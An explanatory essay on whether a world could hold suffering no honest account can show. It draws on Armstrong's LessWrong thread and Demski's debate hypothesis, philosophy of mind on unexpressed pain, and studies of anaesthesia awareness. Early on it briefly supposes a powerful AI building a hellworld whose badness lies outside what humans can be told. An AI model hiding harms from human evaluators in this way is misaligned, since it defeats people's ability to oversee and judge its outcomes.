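# Indescribable hellworlds: could a world be full of suffering that no honest account can show?

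## The thought experiment and the question it raises

An indescribable hellworld is a world that is very bad by human values, but whose badness nobody can explain to a human. The idea comes from writing on AI safety. Stuart Armstrong (2019) posed the question *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* in a post of that name on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The discussion in the comments soon turned to whether a world could hold enormous suffering that nobody ever notices, a question that does not depend on machines.

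The puzzle came from Alexey Turchin, who writes on existential risk and comments on the forum as avturchin. In the thread under Armstrong's post, he imagined a form of suffering far beyond anything felt on Earth ("infinitely worse", as he put it) and felt only by beings that cannot tell anyone about it. Animals, young children and patients just before death feel it. People who can normally speak may feel it too, if the pain is intense enough to stop them speaking while it lasts and they cannot remember it afterwards. Turchin added that he had read of historical cases in which pain kept a person from passing on very important information, though he named none.

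From the outside, this world looks almost exactly like ours. Animals live and die, and so do people, whose lives are normal and, averaged over time, happy. Only an imaginary observer who could feel what every living being feels would find anything wrong, and that observer would find this world incomparably more hellish than ours. Turchin then remarked, "We also could live now in such hellworld but don't know it." The scenario gives no reason to think that we do. Its point is that the way our world looks fits both possibilities.

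### Armstrong's two questions

Armstrong uses "hellworld" to mean a world that has very low value by our own standards. His example is a world in which someone tortures large numbers of simulated minds. Such a world could look good on the surface, even irresistibly good.

The first question was whether a hellworld could be bad in a way that humans would find indescribable. Armstrong thought it could. The things that anyone can describe to us form a finite set, he argued, and those that can be described without changing our values form a much smaller one. A powerful AI trying to build a hellworld could put the hellish parts outside that smaller set, and there is no reason to suppose that only good worlds lie out there. A commenter, John Maxwell, asked what evidence there was for "much smaller". Armstrong invited him to imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without his values changing.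 Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, objected that the lecture would mostly change instrumental values (what we want as a means) and leave terminal values (what we want for its own sake) alone. Armstrong replied that in many areas people have no terminal values until somebody presents them with the problem, and that the values they then form often depend on how it was phrased. So an explanation long enough to convey what is wrong with a world might also change the standard by which the listener judges it.

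In his second question, Armstrong supposes that a powerful AI is on our side and trustworthy, in the sense that whatever it tells us about a world W increases our understanding. If W is an indescribable hellworld, can this AI at least summarise that fact? It could say "it's an indescribable hellworld", but that summary is trivial. In an un-summarisable hellworld, the AI cannot indicate even roughly which human value W violates. Armstrong thought such a world was close to impossible by definition, because our values come from us.

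Armstrong soon stopped keeping the two terms separate. In April 2019, he wrote in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that he had argued that an indescribable hellworld "cannot exist" (Armstrong, 2019). That matches only his January answer to the second question, about summaries. He had given the opposite answer to the first question.

### Describing a kind of world and exhibiting one

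Armstrong agreed with Turchin that we might be living in the world of hidden pain, but pointed out, with a smiley, that "you've just described it to us". If a hellworld counts as indescribable only when nobody can say what is wrong with it, this one doesn't qualify, because Turchin described it in a short forum comment. Armstrong then restated his main question. Suppose that we find ourselves living in W, and that no honest AI can tell us how it might be a hellworld. Is W then "automatically not a hellworld"?

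To describe a kind of world is to say what it would be like, while to exhibit one is to give evidence that a particular world is of that kind. Turchin overlooked this difference when he complained that examples of indescribable hellworlds could not work, since any example is already an explanation. An honest speaker can describe such a world without exhibiting one, just as a jeweller can describe in perfect detail a false diamond that passes every test in the shop without settling whether the stone on the counter is false. After reading Turchin's comment, we know who would be in agony and why that would be bad, but not whether any calf or dying patient actually feels such agony.

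The word "might" in Armstrong's wording blurs this difference slightly. If we take it literally, an honest AI can always describe how W might be a hellworld by repeating Turchin's comment. The "no honest AI can" part of the question could then never be true, and the question would be trivial. It becomes a serious question if we ask for evidence about W itself. A commenter called Dagon came near this reading when he compared a summary to a proof. He suggested that the speaker's task is to find the subset of information about the world that shows us the result is true, whether or not we trust the speaker.

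Turchin's world also differs from the one Armstrong began with. Armstrong worried about badness too complex for us to grasp, and he hoped it could be summarized because a violated value is linked to the people who hold it. In Turchin's world, nearly everyone accepts that extreme pain is bad and needs no AI to explain why, but they don't know that somebody is in pain.

### The conditional and its contrapositive

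The claim in dispute is a conditional:

> If W is a hellworld, then an honest account can exhibit it.

An honest account is anything a truthful, well-informed speaker, such as a trustworthy AI, could tell us that increases our understanding. The claim is that if a world is a hellworld, an honest account can show that it is.

The reassuring inference goes from "nothing was exhibited" to "W is not a hellworld". In symbols this is not-E → not-H, the contrapositive of the claim H → E, so the two are logically equivalent. Only a hellworld that no honest account can exhibit would refute either. Someone who says "the AI looked and found nothing, therefore all is well" has already assumed that hellworlds can be exhibited, and needs a reason for that assumption other than the AI's failure to find one.

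E concerns what an honest account can exhibit, which may be more than a speaker exhibits on a given occasion. A speaker who stopped early or lacked an instrument may exhibit nothing even though there was something to find. The inference from "nothing was exhibited" is therefore the exact contrapositive only when the speaker has told us everything an honest account could contain.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020) later named a close relative of the conditional the "No Indescribable Hellworld hypothesis", which says that there is always some way to explain to a human why a bad option is bad. He calls such an explanation a "defeater". The hypothesis mattered to him because, if every sufficiently bad option has a defeater, human judgement and a trustworthy source of defeaters would be enough to keep us out of the worst outcomes. Demski judged it neither clearly true nor clearly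 false, but he saw some sense in it, since it is hard to say what violating "our values" could mean if the violation were inexplicable to us. This argument has some force when the values are obscure, but much less when the facts are, because an animal's agony can violate our values even if nobody can find it.

Turchin doubted the conditional. He compared the situation to Gödel's theorem, by which some true propositions have no proof, and treated an explanation as a sort of proof. Armstrong answered that this was what he feared, and that he was trying to see whether the concept made sense. The comparison is only suggestive, because Gödel's result concerns what follows from the axioms of a formal system, whereas an honest speaker can collect new evidence. Turchin's other example was bad art, which he can recognise as bad without being able to explain why in formal language. Hidden pain is the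 reverse case, because we have an explanation of the pain but cannot see the pain itself.

### Worlds that hurt their inhabitants and worlds that offend outsiders

A hellworld in Armstrong's sense need not contain any suffering. Sotala, commenting on Armstrong's post, separated two cases. In one, the world violates its inhabitants' own values in a way that makes them suffer. In the other, the inhabitants do not suffer, but we find their lives hellish. His example of the second was a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where people have given up their individuality for a life they consider happy. Sotala doubted that this should be called a hellworld. A world of superficially happy people sounded to him like one of low positive value that could have gone better.

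Sotala also thought that we need to understand our own values better to recognise the *Brave New World* case, whereas for the other case we can take a reasonable definition of suffering and check whether the world contains immense amounts of it. He called this check relatively straightforward. Armstrong objected that it seems hard if someone has deliberately obscured the suffering, and may be impossible if a superintelligence has done so. Sotala accepted this, and claimed only that looking for suffering is still easier than working out what human values are and then checking whether a world satisfies them.

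Turchin's world makes its inhabitants suffer, as do all the hellworlds discussed from here on. It also makes Armstrong's objection harder to set aside, since the pain there goes unnoticed because of who has it, even though nobody has hidden it.

### Consciousness, suffering and report

Sotala's check presupposes a definition of suffering, which in turn rests on the notion of phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like, for that being, to be in its present state. The phrase "something it is like" is best known from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?". There is something it is like to have a toothache and, we assume, nothing it is like to be a stone. Turchin's word "qualia" refers to the particular felt qualities of such states, such as the hurting of a toothache.

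Suffering here means conscious experience that feels bad to the one who has it. Some pain specialists use a narrower definition. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, separate pain from suffering and cite a definition of pain-related suffering as a severely negative response to a perceived threat to one's integrity as a self and identity as a person. That may suit the clinic, where a patient with chronic pain can be losing a whole way of life. Applied to Turchin's world, it could exclude newborns and hens by definition, because they may have no idea of their own identity, even though they could still be in agony.

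A report is any deliberate signal, verbal or not, by which a being conveys what it experiences. A patient who squeezes a nurse's hand on request gives a report. A reflex, such as a leg jerking back from a flame, is behaviour and may well be evidence, but it is not a report because it is not deliberate. Turchin's sufferers cannot speak, but most of them still show behaviour, such as an animal's limp or an infant's cry. For his world to look ordinary, their cries and movements must also give no hint that the pain is worse than anything we know.

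A being may have pain that it cannot report. The International Association for the Study of Pain, whose definition of pain the World Health Organization uses, had to revise that definition to make this clear. The 1979 version included experiences "described in terms of" tissue damage, and critics complained that this favoured verbal self-report over the non-verbal behaviour that observers rely on to detect pain in animals and in people with impaired language. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) recounts how a task force spent nearly two years on a replacement. It consulted the philosopher Peter Singer and two of his colleagues. Singer replied that the old wording confused being in pain with how to tell that someone is in pain, and the three suggested adding a list of verbal, physiological, behavioural and neural signs. The revised definition drops the reference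 to description and defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. An accompanying note adds that a human or an animal may be in pain even if it cannot communicate.

Cohen and colleagues argue that when a patient insists on being in pain but the clinician can find no damage, a scientific definition of pain should let the observer's view prevail over the patient's. They would tie pain to nociception, the body's signalling of damage, which an observer can look for. Turchin's world has the reverse problem, because the sufferer makes no complaint and the observer suspects nothing. A rule that defers to the observer would work there only as well as the observer's methods of detection.

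### Three degrees of hiddenness

How much those means could ever reveal depends on how deeply the suffering is hidden. It may not show in speech or action but still be detectable in the body or brain. For example, a surgical patient who is awake under a paralysing drug cannot move or call out, but a recording of brain activity might show that the patient is conscious.

Suffering may also be hidden because it is tied to a physical difference that nobody can yet measure or interpret. For example, a crab's agony might consist in a pattern of nerve activity that no researcher knows how to read, even though a laboratory might already have recordings of it.

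The last possibility is suffering that makes no physical difference. Two dogs asleep by the fire might be identical down to the last atom, yet one is content and the other is in torment. No measurement could tell them apart. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether such a pair is possible.

Turchin does not make clear which of these he means. Pain that stops people from speaking presumably acts on the brain, which suggests one of the milder degrees. Other phrases in the same comment suggest the extreme one. He called the inhabitants "reverse-p-zombies", after the imaginary zombies of philosophy that act like us but feel nothing, and said that nobody can describe their world mainly because most people do not believe in qualia. He also said that the world's "observable characteristics" would not be hellish, which could refer to what a visitor sees, what a laboratory can measure, or every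 physical fact there is.

Whether the conditional is true depends on what the pain is hidden from. If it is hidden only from behaviour, an honest speaker with the right equipment can show it. If it is hidden from present instruments, the answer depends on how much the speaker knows, and an AI that understood nervous systems far better than we do might succeed where our researchers fail. But if a world could contain suffering that no physical fact reveals, no speaker could produce evidence of it, and the conditional would be false.

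## Imagined beings whose pain never shows

Turchin's world must contain beings whose pain does not show in anything they do. For some decades of the twentieth century, many philosophers would have called that idea confused because they accepted logical behaviourism, the doctrine that a statement about pain is really a statement about what somebody does or would do. Hilary Putnam (1965) attacked this doctrine in *Brains and Behavior* by describing people who are in agony and give no sign of it.

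Logical behaviourism came from the Vienna positivists of about 1930. They hoped to rewrite statements about minds as statements about behaviour, following the example of logicians who had rewritten statements about numbers as statements about sets. Nobody ever carried this out. By the time Putnam wrote, the doctrine's defenders claimed only that the meaning of the word "pain" guarantees some link to behaviour, perhaps just that people in pain normally wince or complain.

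Putnam thought "pain" works more like the name of a disease. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms. When they found the virus, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The disease causes the symptoms and can occur without them. In the same way, we identify pain by the wincing and cries of "ouch" that it normally causes, but it can occur without them.

### Super-spartans and X-worlders

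Putnam's "super-spartans" have trained for years to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't sob, sweat or clench their fists, and they mention pain, if at all, in a pleasant, even voice. But they dislike pain as much as we do. A behaviourist might point out that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing the adults' ideals.

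Then one super-spartan adopts our way of life. He starts to groan as we do, and says his pains are no worse than before. A behaviourist can now accept that the whole species feels pain, but must add that it would have been improper to say so if this one man had never lived.

The inhabitants of the "X-world" suppress every sign of pain, even talk of it. An X-worlder may think that he will scream if this goes on another minute, and that a scream would disgrace his family, but he pretends not to know the word "pain". If the story is coherent, we can't infer anything about a person's behaviour just from the fact that he is in pain, not even that he will probably groan. What a person in pain does also depends on his beliefs, desires and ideals.

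A behaviourist could answer that X-worlders would still scream if they stopped caring about family honour, and that this disposition is their pain. But caring is a mental state, so the analysis explains one mental state in terms of another. Speaks (2006), in *Some objections to behaviorism*, treats this as a general difficulty for behaviourism. The behaviourist's best reply is that nobody could tell an X-worlder from a person who really doesn't know what pain is, so the supposed difference between them is empty.

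Putnam answered that we couldn't tell X-worlders from beings who feel no pain by their overt behaviour, but could still examine their brains. Suppose that instruments record a characteristic spike whenever a human being is in pain, and record the same spike in X-worlders. The behaviourist will object that we found this correlation in normal people, which X-worlders are not. Putnam conceded the point, since a spike could have almost any cause. He then imagined that brains emit "V-waves", which a simple scheme decodes into English sentences matching what people are thinking. If the X-worlders' V-waves decode into complaints about unbearable pain, chance is not a serious explanation. Scientists reason similarly when they infer from lines in sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has heated cadmium there. We would have to reconsider whether X-worlders feel pain if they also emitted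 "W-waves" that decoded into gloating about having fooled us with the V-waves.

The method works only if the X-worlders have thoughts that can be put into sentences. Turchin's calves and infants presumably have no such thoughts. For them we would have only something like the spike, a correlation established in adults who can talk. By Putnam's account, that is not enough to verify pain in a different kind of being.

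Some real differences in experience also go unnoticed, though they are much less deeply hidden, because asking people about them helps. In *Hidden Differences in Phenomenal Experience*, Lupyan, Uchiyama and colleagues (2023) point out that people vary widely in how much they can picture in the mind's eye, and that people at both extremes tend to assume everyone is like them.

### Wittgenstein's doubt

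Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* raises a doubt about whether we understand such stories as well as we think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* quotes his remark that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it has sensations or is conscious. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* reproduces another passage, in which he asks what it would be like if people showed no outward signs of pain and considers the reply that nobody could then teach a child a word for pain.

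Wittgenstein's best-known remark on this is that an "inner process" stands in need of outward criteria. *Wittgenstein on Inner Processes and Outward Criteria* (1977) argues that many readers have probably seriously misunderstood it, and scholars still dispute whether he was any kind of behaviourist. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, even an itch gets its identity from a practice of expression, reaction and speech that people can share, and nobody can settle what "itch" means by looking inward and attaching a name.

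Putnam replied that people who argue this way confuse what we need in order to talk about pain with what must be true for pain to exist. Turchin's world also has everything people need to talk about pain, since they yelp when they stub a toe and teach their children the word, and animals there limp and cry.

The claim that such pain is "infinitely worse" than ours is harder to defend. We learn to rank other people's pains largely from how they react, and Turchin stipulates that the reactions are ordinary, so a calf in agony would limp just as a slightly sore calf would. His defender can say that each of us knows from our own case what it is for one pain to be worse than another, and can extend the scale upwards. Wittgenstein distrusted this appeal to one's own case. His doubt has most force against a pain connected to nothing else. If the calf's agony made a difference in its nervous system,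 researchers might eventually have an outward criterion for it.

### Zombies and reverse zombies

Philosophical zombies are the opposite case, because they show pain they don't feel. *Qualia* (Kind 2026) describes Zoe and ZombieZoe, who are identical molecule for molecule. When ZombieZoe stubs her toe, she winces and says "ouch" like Zoe, but feels nothing. Philosophers use the case to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, because physicalism implies that physically identical beings must feel the same.

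Turchin's reverse zombie behaves like an ordinary being but feels far more. If it is a molecular duplicate of the ordinary being, its possibility would refute physicalism, just as ZombieZoe's would. If the two are alike only in behaviour, its possibility would not threaten physicalism, and an X-worlder already comes close to being this kind of reverse zombie.

Physicalists have several replies to the zombie argument, and two of them apply equally well to reverse zombies. One is that people who claim to imagine a zombie are really imagining a creature that differs from us in some small physical way. The other is that imagination is a poor guide to what is possible in our world. Kind also reports an argument that zombies are unimaginable because we would have to imagine one from the inside, where there is nothing to imagine. That argument doesn't work against a reverse zombie, which has experiences.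 But a reverse zombie's thoughts raise a different problem, because if thinking depends on the brain, one whose brain matches that of a person with a slight headache calmly believes that it has a slight headache while it is in agony.

### Fading and dancing qualia

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, built two arguments on mismatches of this sort. They defend what he calls the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain and in corresponding states, have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. It covers the states each part can be in, how those states depend on earlier states and inputs, and how they produce outputs. Silicon chips could in principle share this pattern with neurons.

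The fading qualia argument assumes the opposite and draws out the consequences:

1. Suppose that a silicon robot has exactly the functional organisation of some conscious person but feels nothing.
2. Turn the person into the robot by replacing neurons with chips that do the same job, a few at a time. The organisation, and so the behaviour, stays the same throughout.
3. Experience must disappear somewhere along the way. If it vanishes all at once, replacing a single neuron can extinguish a whole field of experience, and the laws of nature would contain a sudden jump unlike any we know.
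4. If it fades gradually, there is a halfway being, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe admires the bright red uniforms but sees a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge.
5. Joe is rational and nothing in his thinking has malfunctioned, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which case the robot is conscious too.

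John Searle had suggested that someone in Joe's position might know the truth, try to cry out, and hear his own voice calmly say something else. Such a person would suffer terribly without showing it. Chalmers replied that this could not happen, because a new belief or a new desire to cry out has to correspond to some change in the system's processing, and the processing has not changed.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that rational beings judge their own experience correctly. A sceptic can ask why this premise should hold for Joe, who is half robot, since our confidence in it comes from people with ordinary brains. Anyone who refused to take the robot's word about its feelings may see little reason to take Joe's.

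The dancing qualia argument also covers twins whose experiences differ in kind. Suppose that a person sees red where a silicon twin sees blue, and that a series of intermediate cases connects them, each with another tenth of the brain replaced by silicon. Ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue, so two neighbours in the series must differ noticeably. Suppose the first neighbour also has a backup copy of the silicon circuit that distinguishes the second, and a switch between the old circuit and the new. Flipping the switch changes the experience from red to blue and back again. But the organisation is the same either way, so the person notices nothing, however attentive they are. Chalmers considers this even harder to accept than the case of Joe.

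Both arguments adapt to reverse zombies. Suppose a man has a slight headache and his functional twin is in agony. Someone halfway between them would be in severe pain but sincerely report a twinge, which is the reverse of Joe's case and no more plausible. A defender might suppose that the twin's pains are all magnified in the same proportion, so that he still ranks them correctly. Chalmers admits that the fading argument fails against inverted colours for a similar reason, since the intermediate beings still draw all the right distinctions. The dancing argument still applies, however. If the agony is a thousand times worse than the headache, at least one of ten steps must roughly double the pain, and if it is infinitely worse, some step must go from finite to infinite pain. Flipping the switch would then move the man into torment and out again without changing his behaviour.

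These arguments count strongly against one kind of hidden suffering, but they need not apply to Turchin's world. Calves and newborns may form no judgements about their own experience, in which case they can't misjudge it. Dying patients may be too impaired to count as the rational subjects Chalmers has in mind. And a pain so bad that it stops an adult from speaking has already changed their functional organisation.

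A larger gap is that the principle implies that functional twins feel the same but doesn't determine how much they feel. Suppose every calf with a certain brain organisation is in agony. Any two such calves feel the same, so the principle holds. It would help if we already knew how some calf's functional twin felt, but we don't.

### Experience that escapes its owner

Shiller, in *Hidden Qualia*, challenges Chalmers's premise more directly. He argues that we may have vivid experiences that we cannot discover by introspection, because nothing connects them to our beliefs. An air conditioner's hum may be part of the experience of an interesting lecture even when nobody attends to it. Some experiences are harder to attend to than others, and Shiller sees no principled reason why experience would have to stop at any particular level of difficulty. He adds that if animals have experiences but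 cannot form beliefs about them, those experiences are already hidden in his sense.

He also thinks we probably have some hidden experience. Introspection evolved under the same kinds of limits as eyesight, so it would be surprising if it detected everything. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps guide movement, contains most of the brain's neurons but has few links to the regions where beliefs form, so it might produce feelings we don't know about. Duplicated processing in the brain's two halves, random neural noise, deep sleep, or activity too constant to notice might do the same. If each of these five sources had an independent one-in-ten chance of producing hidden experience, the chance that at least one did would be about 41 per cent.

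They are hardly independent, though, because all five assume that someone can have an experience without believing she has it. Putnam would reject this for severe pain, which he held nobody can have without knowing it. Shiller also does not argue that any hidden experience is painful. His proposal is compatible with organisational invariance, since a functional twin would have a matching cerebellum and presumably the same hidden feelings. But if he is right, even a sincere and intelligent adult could be mistaken about how much she suffers, and her denial would be weaker evidence than it seems.

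### How much each theory of mind allows

How deeply suffering could hide depends on what suffering is, and the main theories of mind disagree about that.

| Theory | Hidden from behaviour | Hidden from present instruments | Hidden from all physical facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical behaviourism: pain is actual and possible behaviour | Only while the sufferer has no occasion to show it | Only to the same extent | No |
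| Functionalism: pain is whatever plays a certain role among causes, other mental states and actions | Yes | Yes | No, if the role is carried out physically |
| Mind–brain identity: pain is a kind of brain process | Yes | Yes, even between functional twins | No |
| Property dualism: feelings are non-physical properties that depend on physical ones by natural law | Yes | Yes | Conceivable, though the laws may forbid it |
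| Illusionism: feelings as usually conceived do not exist | Yes | Yes | No |

Functionalists can easily accept super-spartans, since these beings still want to scream and just don't do it. Putnam was already sketching a view of this kind, on which the same organisation could go with almost any outward behaviour. An identity theorist can go further and allow two systems that work in exactly the same way but feel different amounts of pain because they are made of different stuff. Chalmers argues against this possibility.

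Property dualism comes closest to Turchin's most extreme world. Chalmers defends invariance only as a law of nature, and Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that this allows for worlds with other laws, in which functional twins differ in experience. We can imagine a world that matches ours atom for atom but has harsher laws, so that the brain states we associate with a sore hoof bring agony. Every calf there would suffer, and no measurement inside that world could distinguish it from ours. Chalmers could still object that talking adults there would feel one thing and believe they felt another, but this objection has little force for calves.

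Frankish (2024) complains in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* that theorists have proposed very different laws, including some under which only humans have experiences and others under which every particle does, and that no experiment can confirm any of them. Researchers can only correlate brain states with the responses they already take to be signs of consciousness.

### Suffering without qualia

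Frankish avoids the problem by denying that experience has a private aspect that only its owner can ever know. He thinks the brain monitors its own reactions and represents them in a simplified way, which convinces us that we are directly aware of a pure inner quality. On his view, pain itself is an enormously complex set of bodily and psychological reactions to harm, including changes in attention, mood and motivation.

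Galen Strawson objects that if illusionism is true, there is no suffering, and nobody has ever hurt anyone. Frankish replies that biologists who gave up the idea of a vital force did not deny that people are alive. They gave a new account of what life is, and he offers a new account of what pain is. He also locates consciousness in the reactions, not in the brain's monitoring of them, so a calf that never reflects on its pain can still be in pain. An illusionist can therefore take most of Turchin's scenario seriously and look for the agony in the calf's nervous system. Illusionism does exclude extra agony that makes no difference to any reaction, because it leaves nothing besides the reactions for that agony to consist of.

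It is less clear why the reactions should matter morally. *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* presents illusionists with a choice. If they base value on phenomenal experience while denying that such experience exists, they may have to revise much of ethics. If they don't base value on it, they need an argument for that position, and perhaps another account of what makes pain bad, such as the sufferer's desire that it stop. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer (2024), who leans towards a strong form of illusionism, suggests that the debate over which beings matter could continue in terms of "quasi-phenomenal" consciousness, roughly the real states we mistake for phenomenal ones.

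This bears on Turchin's remark, under Armstrong's post, that disbelief in qualia is the main obstacle to describing his world. That is probably false of most people. According to Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, the idea that consciousness is an illusion strikes most people as absurd. Many have never heard the word "qualia", but they know what it means for a calf to be in agony. Disbelief wouldn't prevent description either, since an illusionist understands the sentence "these two calves are physically identical and only one is in torment" well enough to say why it can't be true.

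### From possible to actual

The super-spartans show that pain does not have to appear in behaviour, so a world could look ordinary and still contain a great deal of pain. They are not evidence of how much pain any real animal or patient feels. There may be some biological reasons to expect pain and behaviour to go together. Whether researchers can study an experience that nobody reports is a further problem.

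Putnam also proposed that if a being is in the same state as a person in pain in every respect known to matter, and we have no reason to suspect that some unknown respect matters too, we should not invent one. Applied in reverse, this rule gives us good reason to dismiss a reverse zombie who is physically just like a neighbour with a slight headache. It does much less to reassure us about a newborn or a crab, because their nervous systems differ from an adult human's in many known ways, and we don't yet know which of those differences matter.

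## Surgical patients who are conscious but cannot move or remember

In the 1940s, some doctors accidentally produced something close to a super-spartan when they operated on patients under curare, a South American dart poison they mistook for a general anaesthetic. Curare acts on the junctions between nerves and muscles, leaving the whole body limp but having almost no effect on the brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, recounts that the patients lay through major surgery without a frown or a moan. When the drug wore off, they complained bitterly that they had been awake and had felt every stroke of the scalpel. The doctors didn't believe them, perhaps because most of them were infants and small children. Opinion changed only when a doctor underwent an elaborate test under curare and confirmed what the patients had said.

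Those patients could at least complain afterwards, but a patient who wakes during an operation today may be unable to, because some of the drugs used also prevent memories from forming.

### How one drug can hide another's failure

General anaesthesia usually combines several drugs. One makes the patient unconscious and another dulls pain. A third often paralyses the muscles, so that the anaesthetist can insert a breathing tube and the body doesn't jerk during surgery. Several of these drugs also interfere with memory. Conscious Entities (2013), a blog about the philosophy of mind, points out that a drug which seems to stop pain may only stop us remembering it, caring about it or complaining of it.

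A drug can produce one of these effects without the others. According to Dennett, barbiturates relieve no pain at doses too small to cause unconsciousness, while nitrous oxide (laughing gas) reliably relieves pain at such doses. It also takes less anaesthetic to block memory than to cause unconsciousness. So a patient who receives too little anaesthetic may be awake but unable to move, because the paralysing drug is working, and unable to remember any of it the next day. The staff see a still body and later hear no complaint, as they would if everything had gone well.

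Hospitals count cases of "anaesthesia awareness", but the term normally covers only patients who remember being conscious. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness*, a review from 2025, shows how much the count depends on the method. A national audit in the UK and Ireland, which relied on patients to report awareness themselves, found one case in 19,600 anaesthetics, or one in 8,000 when the patient had received a paralysing drug. Studies that ask patients a standard set of questions find about one in 1,000. Asking patients directly therefore raises the figure about twentyfold, but it still misses those who were conscious and have forgotten.

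### Dennett's mixture

Dennett imagined adding a second drug to the curare, one that has no effect on experience for some hours and then erases all memory of them. Patients given the mixture would be in agony throughout the operation but wake with nothing to report, and they could not tell from their own experience that they had not had a real anaesthetic. Dennett thought most people would refuse the mixture as a substitute for anaesthesia, even if it were cheaper and safer. He then asked how we know that the anaesthetics in ordinary use are not mixtures of this kind.

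He had some reason to ask. Anaesthetists were already using curare together with drugs that cause amnesia. One prominent anaesthetist told him that if a patient might have been awake, they sometimes gave scopolamine, which disrupts memory, "to get us off the hook". Doctors had also combined scopolamine with morphine or a sedative to produce "twilight sleep" in women giving birth. A pharmacology textbook called the result "obstetrical amnesia or analgesia", as if forgetting pain were much the same as not feeling it.

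Dennett thought it begged the question to say that anaesthetised patients feel no pain because they are unconscious. He argued that without a theory of consciousness, we can't tell unconsciousness from a strange form of paralysis. Very deep anaesthesia would remove the doubt by shutting down almost the whole central nervous system, but anaesthetists avoid it because it brings the patient close to death.

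Dennett's own answer was physiological. General anaesthetics suppress the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem that arouses the cortex. Signals from the wound still reach the cortex, but they die out there without spreading. He held that pain results from a process of perceptual analysis, which the cortex cannot complete unless it is aroused. He concluded that general anaesthetics are "not misnamed", meaning that they do prevent feeling.

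That is a good reason to trust the drugs when they work as intended, but an anaesthetist can't use it to check whether the woman on the table has had enough. Dennett observed that practice was moving towards shallower, safer anaesthesia, with paralysing and amnesia-inducing drugs to deal with whatever it left uncontrolled. But he added that a paralysed patient's silence is only a practical obstacle, since electrodes on the motor nerves could in principle let her signal.

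### A hand that the drug does not reach

An anaesthetist named Tunstall introduced a simpler method in the 1970s, the isolated forearm technique. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, an article from 2025, and *General Anesthesia*, a review of anaesthesia as a way to study consciousness, both describe how it works:

1. The anaesthetist gives the drugs that should make the patient unconscious.
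2. A cuff, inflated around one arm, stops blood from reaching the forearm.
3. The anaesthetist injects the paralysing drug into the other arm. It spreads through the rest of the body but cannot get past the cuff.
4. Once the drug has left the bloodstream, the cuff can come off. A nerve stimulator on each hand confirms that only the protected one still works.
5. Someone holds that hand and asks the patient to squeeze.

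Researchers say that a patient who squeezes a hand on request has "connected consciousness", meaning she is conscious of the world around her. A dreaming patient is conscious too, but disconnected from her surroundings, so she would probably not respond.

In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017) used the technique on 260 adults at six sites during routine anaesthesia, once the breathing tube was in. Twelve (4.6 per cent) responded, and five of those squeezed a second time to signal pain. Of the 253 participants interviewed later, none explicitly remembered anything from the operation, so interviews alone would have found no cases of awareness.

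The responders in that study were younger on average than the others, so the next study focused on young adults. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, tested 338 patients aged 18 to 40, again shortly after intubation. Thirty-seven (11 per cent) responded, including 13 per cent of the women and 6 per cent of the men. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), about half of the responders signalled pain when asked to squeeze twice if they felt any. That is roughly one in twenty of all the patients. The patients had also heard a list of 16 words under anaesthesia, and ScienceAlert reports that researchers asked them for the words an hour after they woke. Nobody remembered the commands, though one person clearly recalled the surgery.

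Both studies tested patients soon after intubation, and the second did so before surgery began. The pain may therefore have come from the tube, and neither study shows that anyone felt the incision. The lapse also seems partly preventable, since patients who received anaesthetic continuously until the anaesthetist started to insert the tube had less than half the odds of responding.

Other studies report very different rates. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a review from August 2026, cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8 per cent) responded at some point. The pooled rate was 19.7 per cent while patients were going under and 31.2 per cent while the anaesthetic was meant to keep them under. Pandit (2025), in *Absence of Movement to Command With a Pseudo-"Isolated Forearm Technique"*, reported no movement to command in patients who had received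 no paralysing drug, were breathing for themselves and had a brain monitor attached. There is probably no single rate for general anaesthesia. The meta-analysis combined different drug regimens, and Sanders and colleagues, who studied routine practice, found a rate up to ten times lower than they had expected from earlier work, though they called their figure conservative.

### What a squeeze shows

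A patient's hand can close involuntarily. Lennertz and colleagues checked for this by also saying something nonsensical to their patients. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the opposite. If the wording had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. So the wording probably mattered, but some of the squeezes may have been involuntary. Involuntary squeezes are a bigger problem for the pain signal than for the first response, because a hand that happens to close twice counts as a report of pain.

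Most of the dispute is about patients who do understand the command. The 2025 article on movements during anaesthesia cites a systematic review in which patients consistently failed to use their free hand to attract attention. One would expect someone who woke up in agony during surgery to wave that hand, but these patients lie still until someone speaks to them. On this sceptical reading, they can process and carry out a request, but they aren't awake in the way that people who later describe a terrifying operation were.

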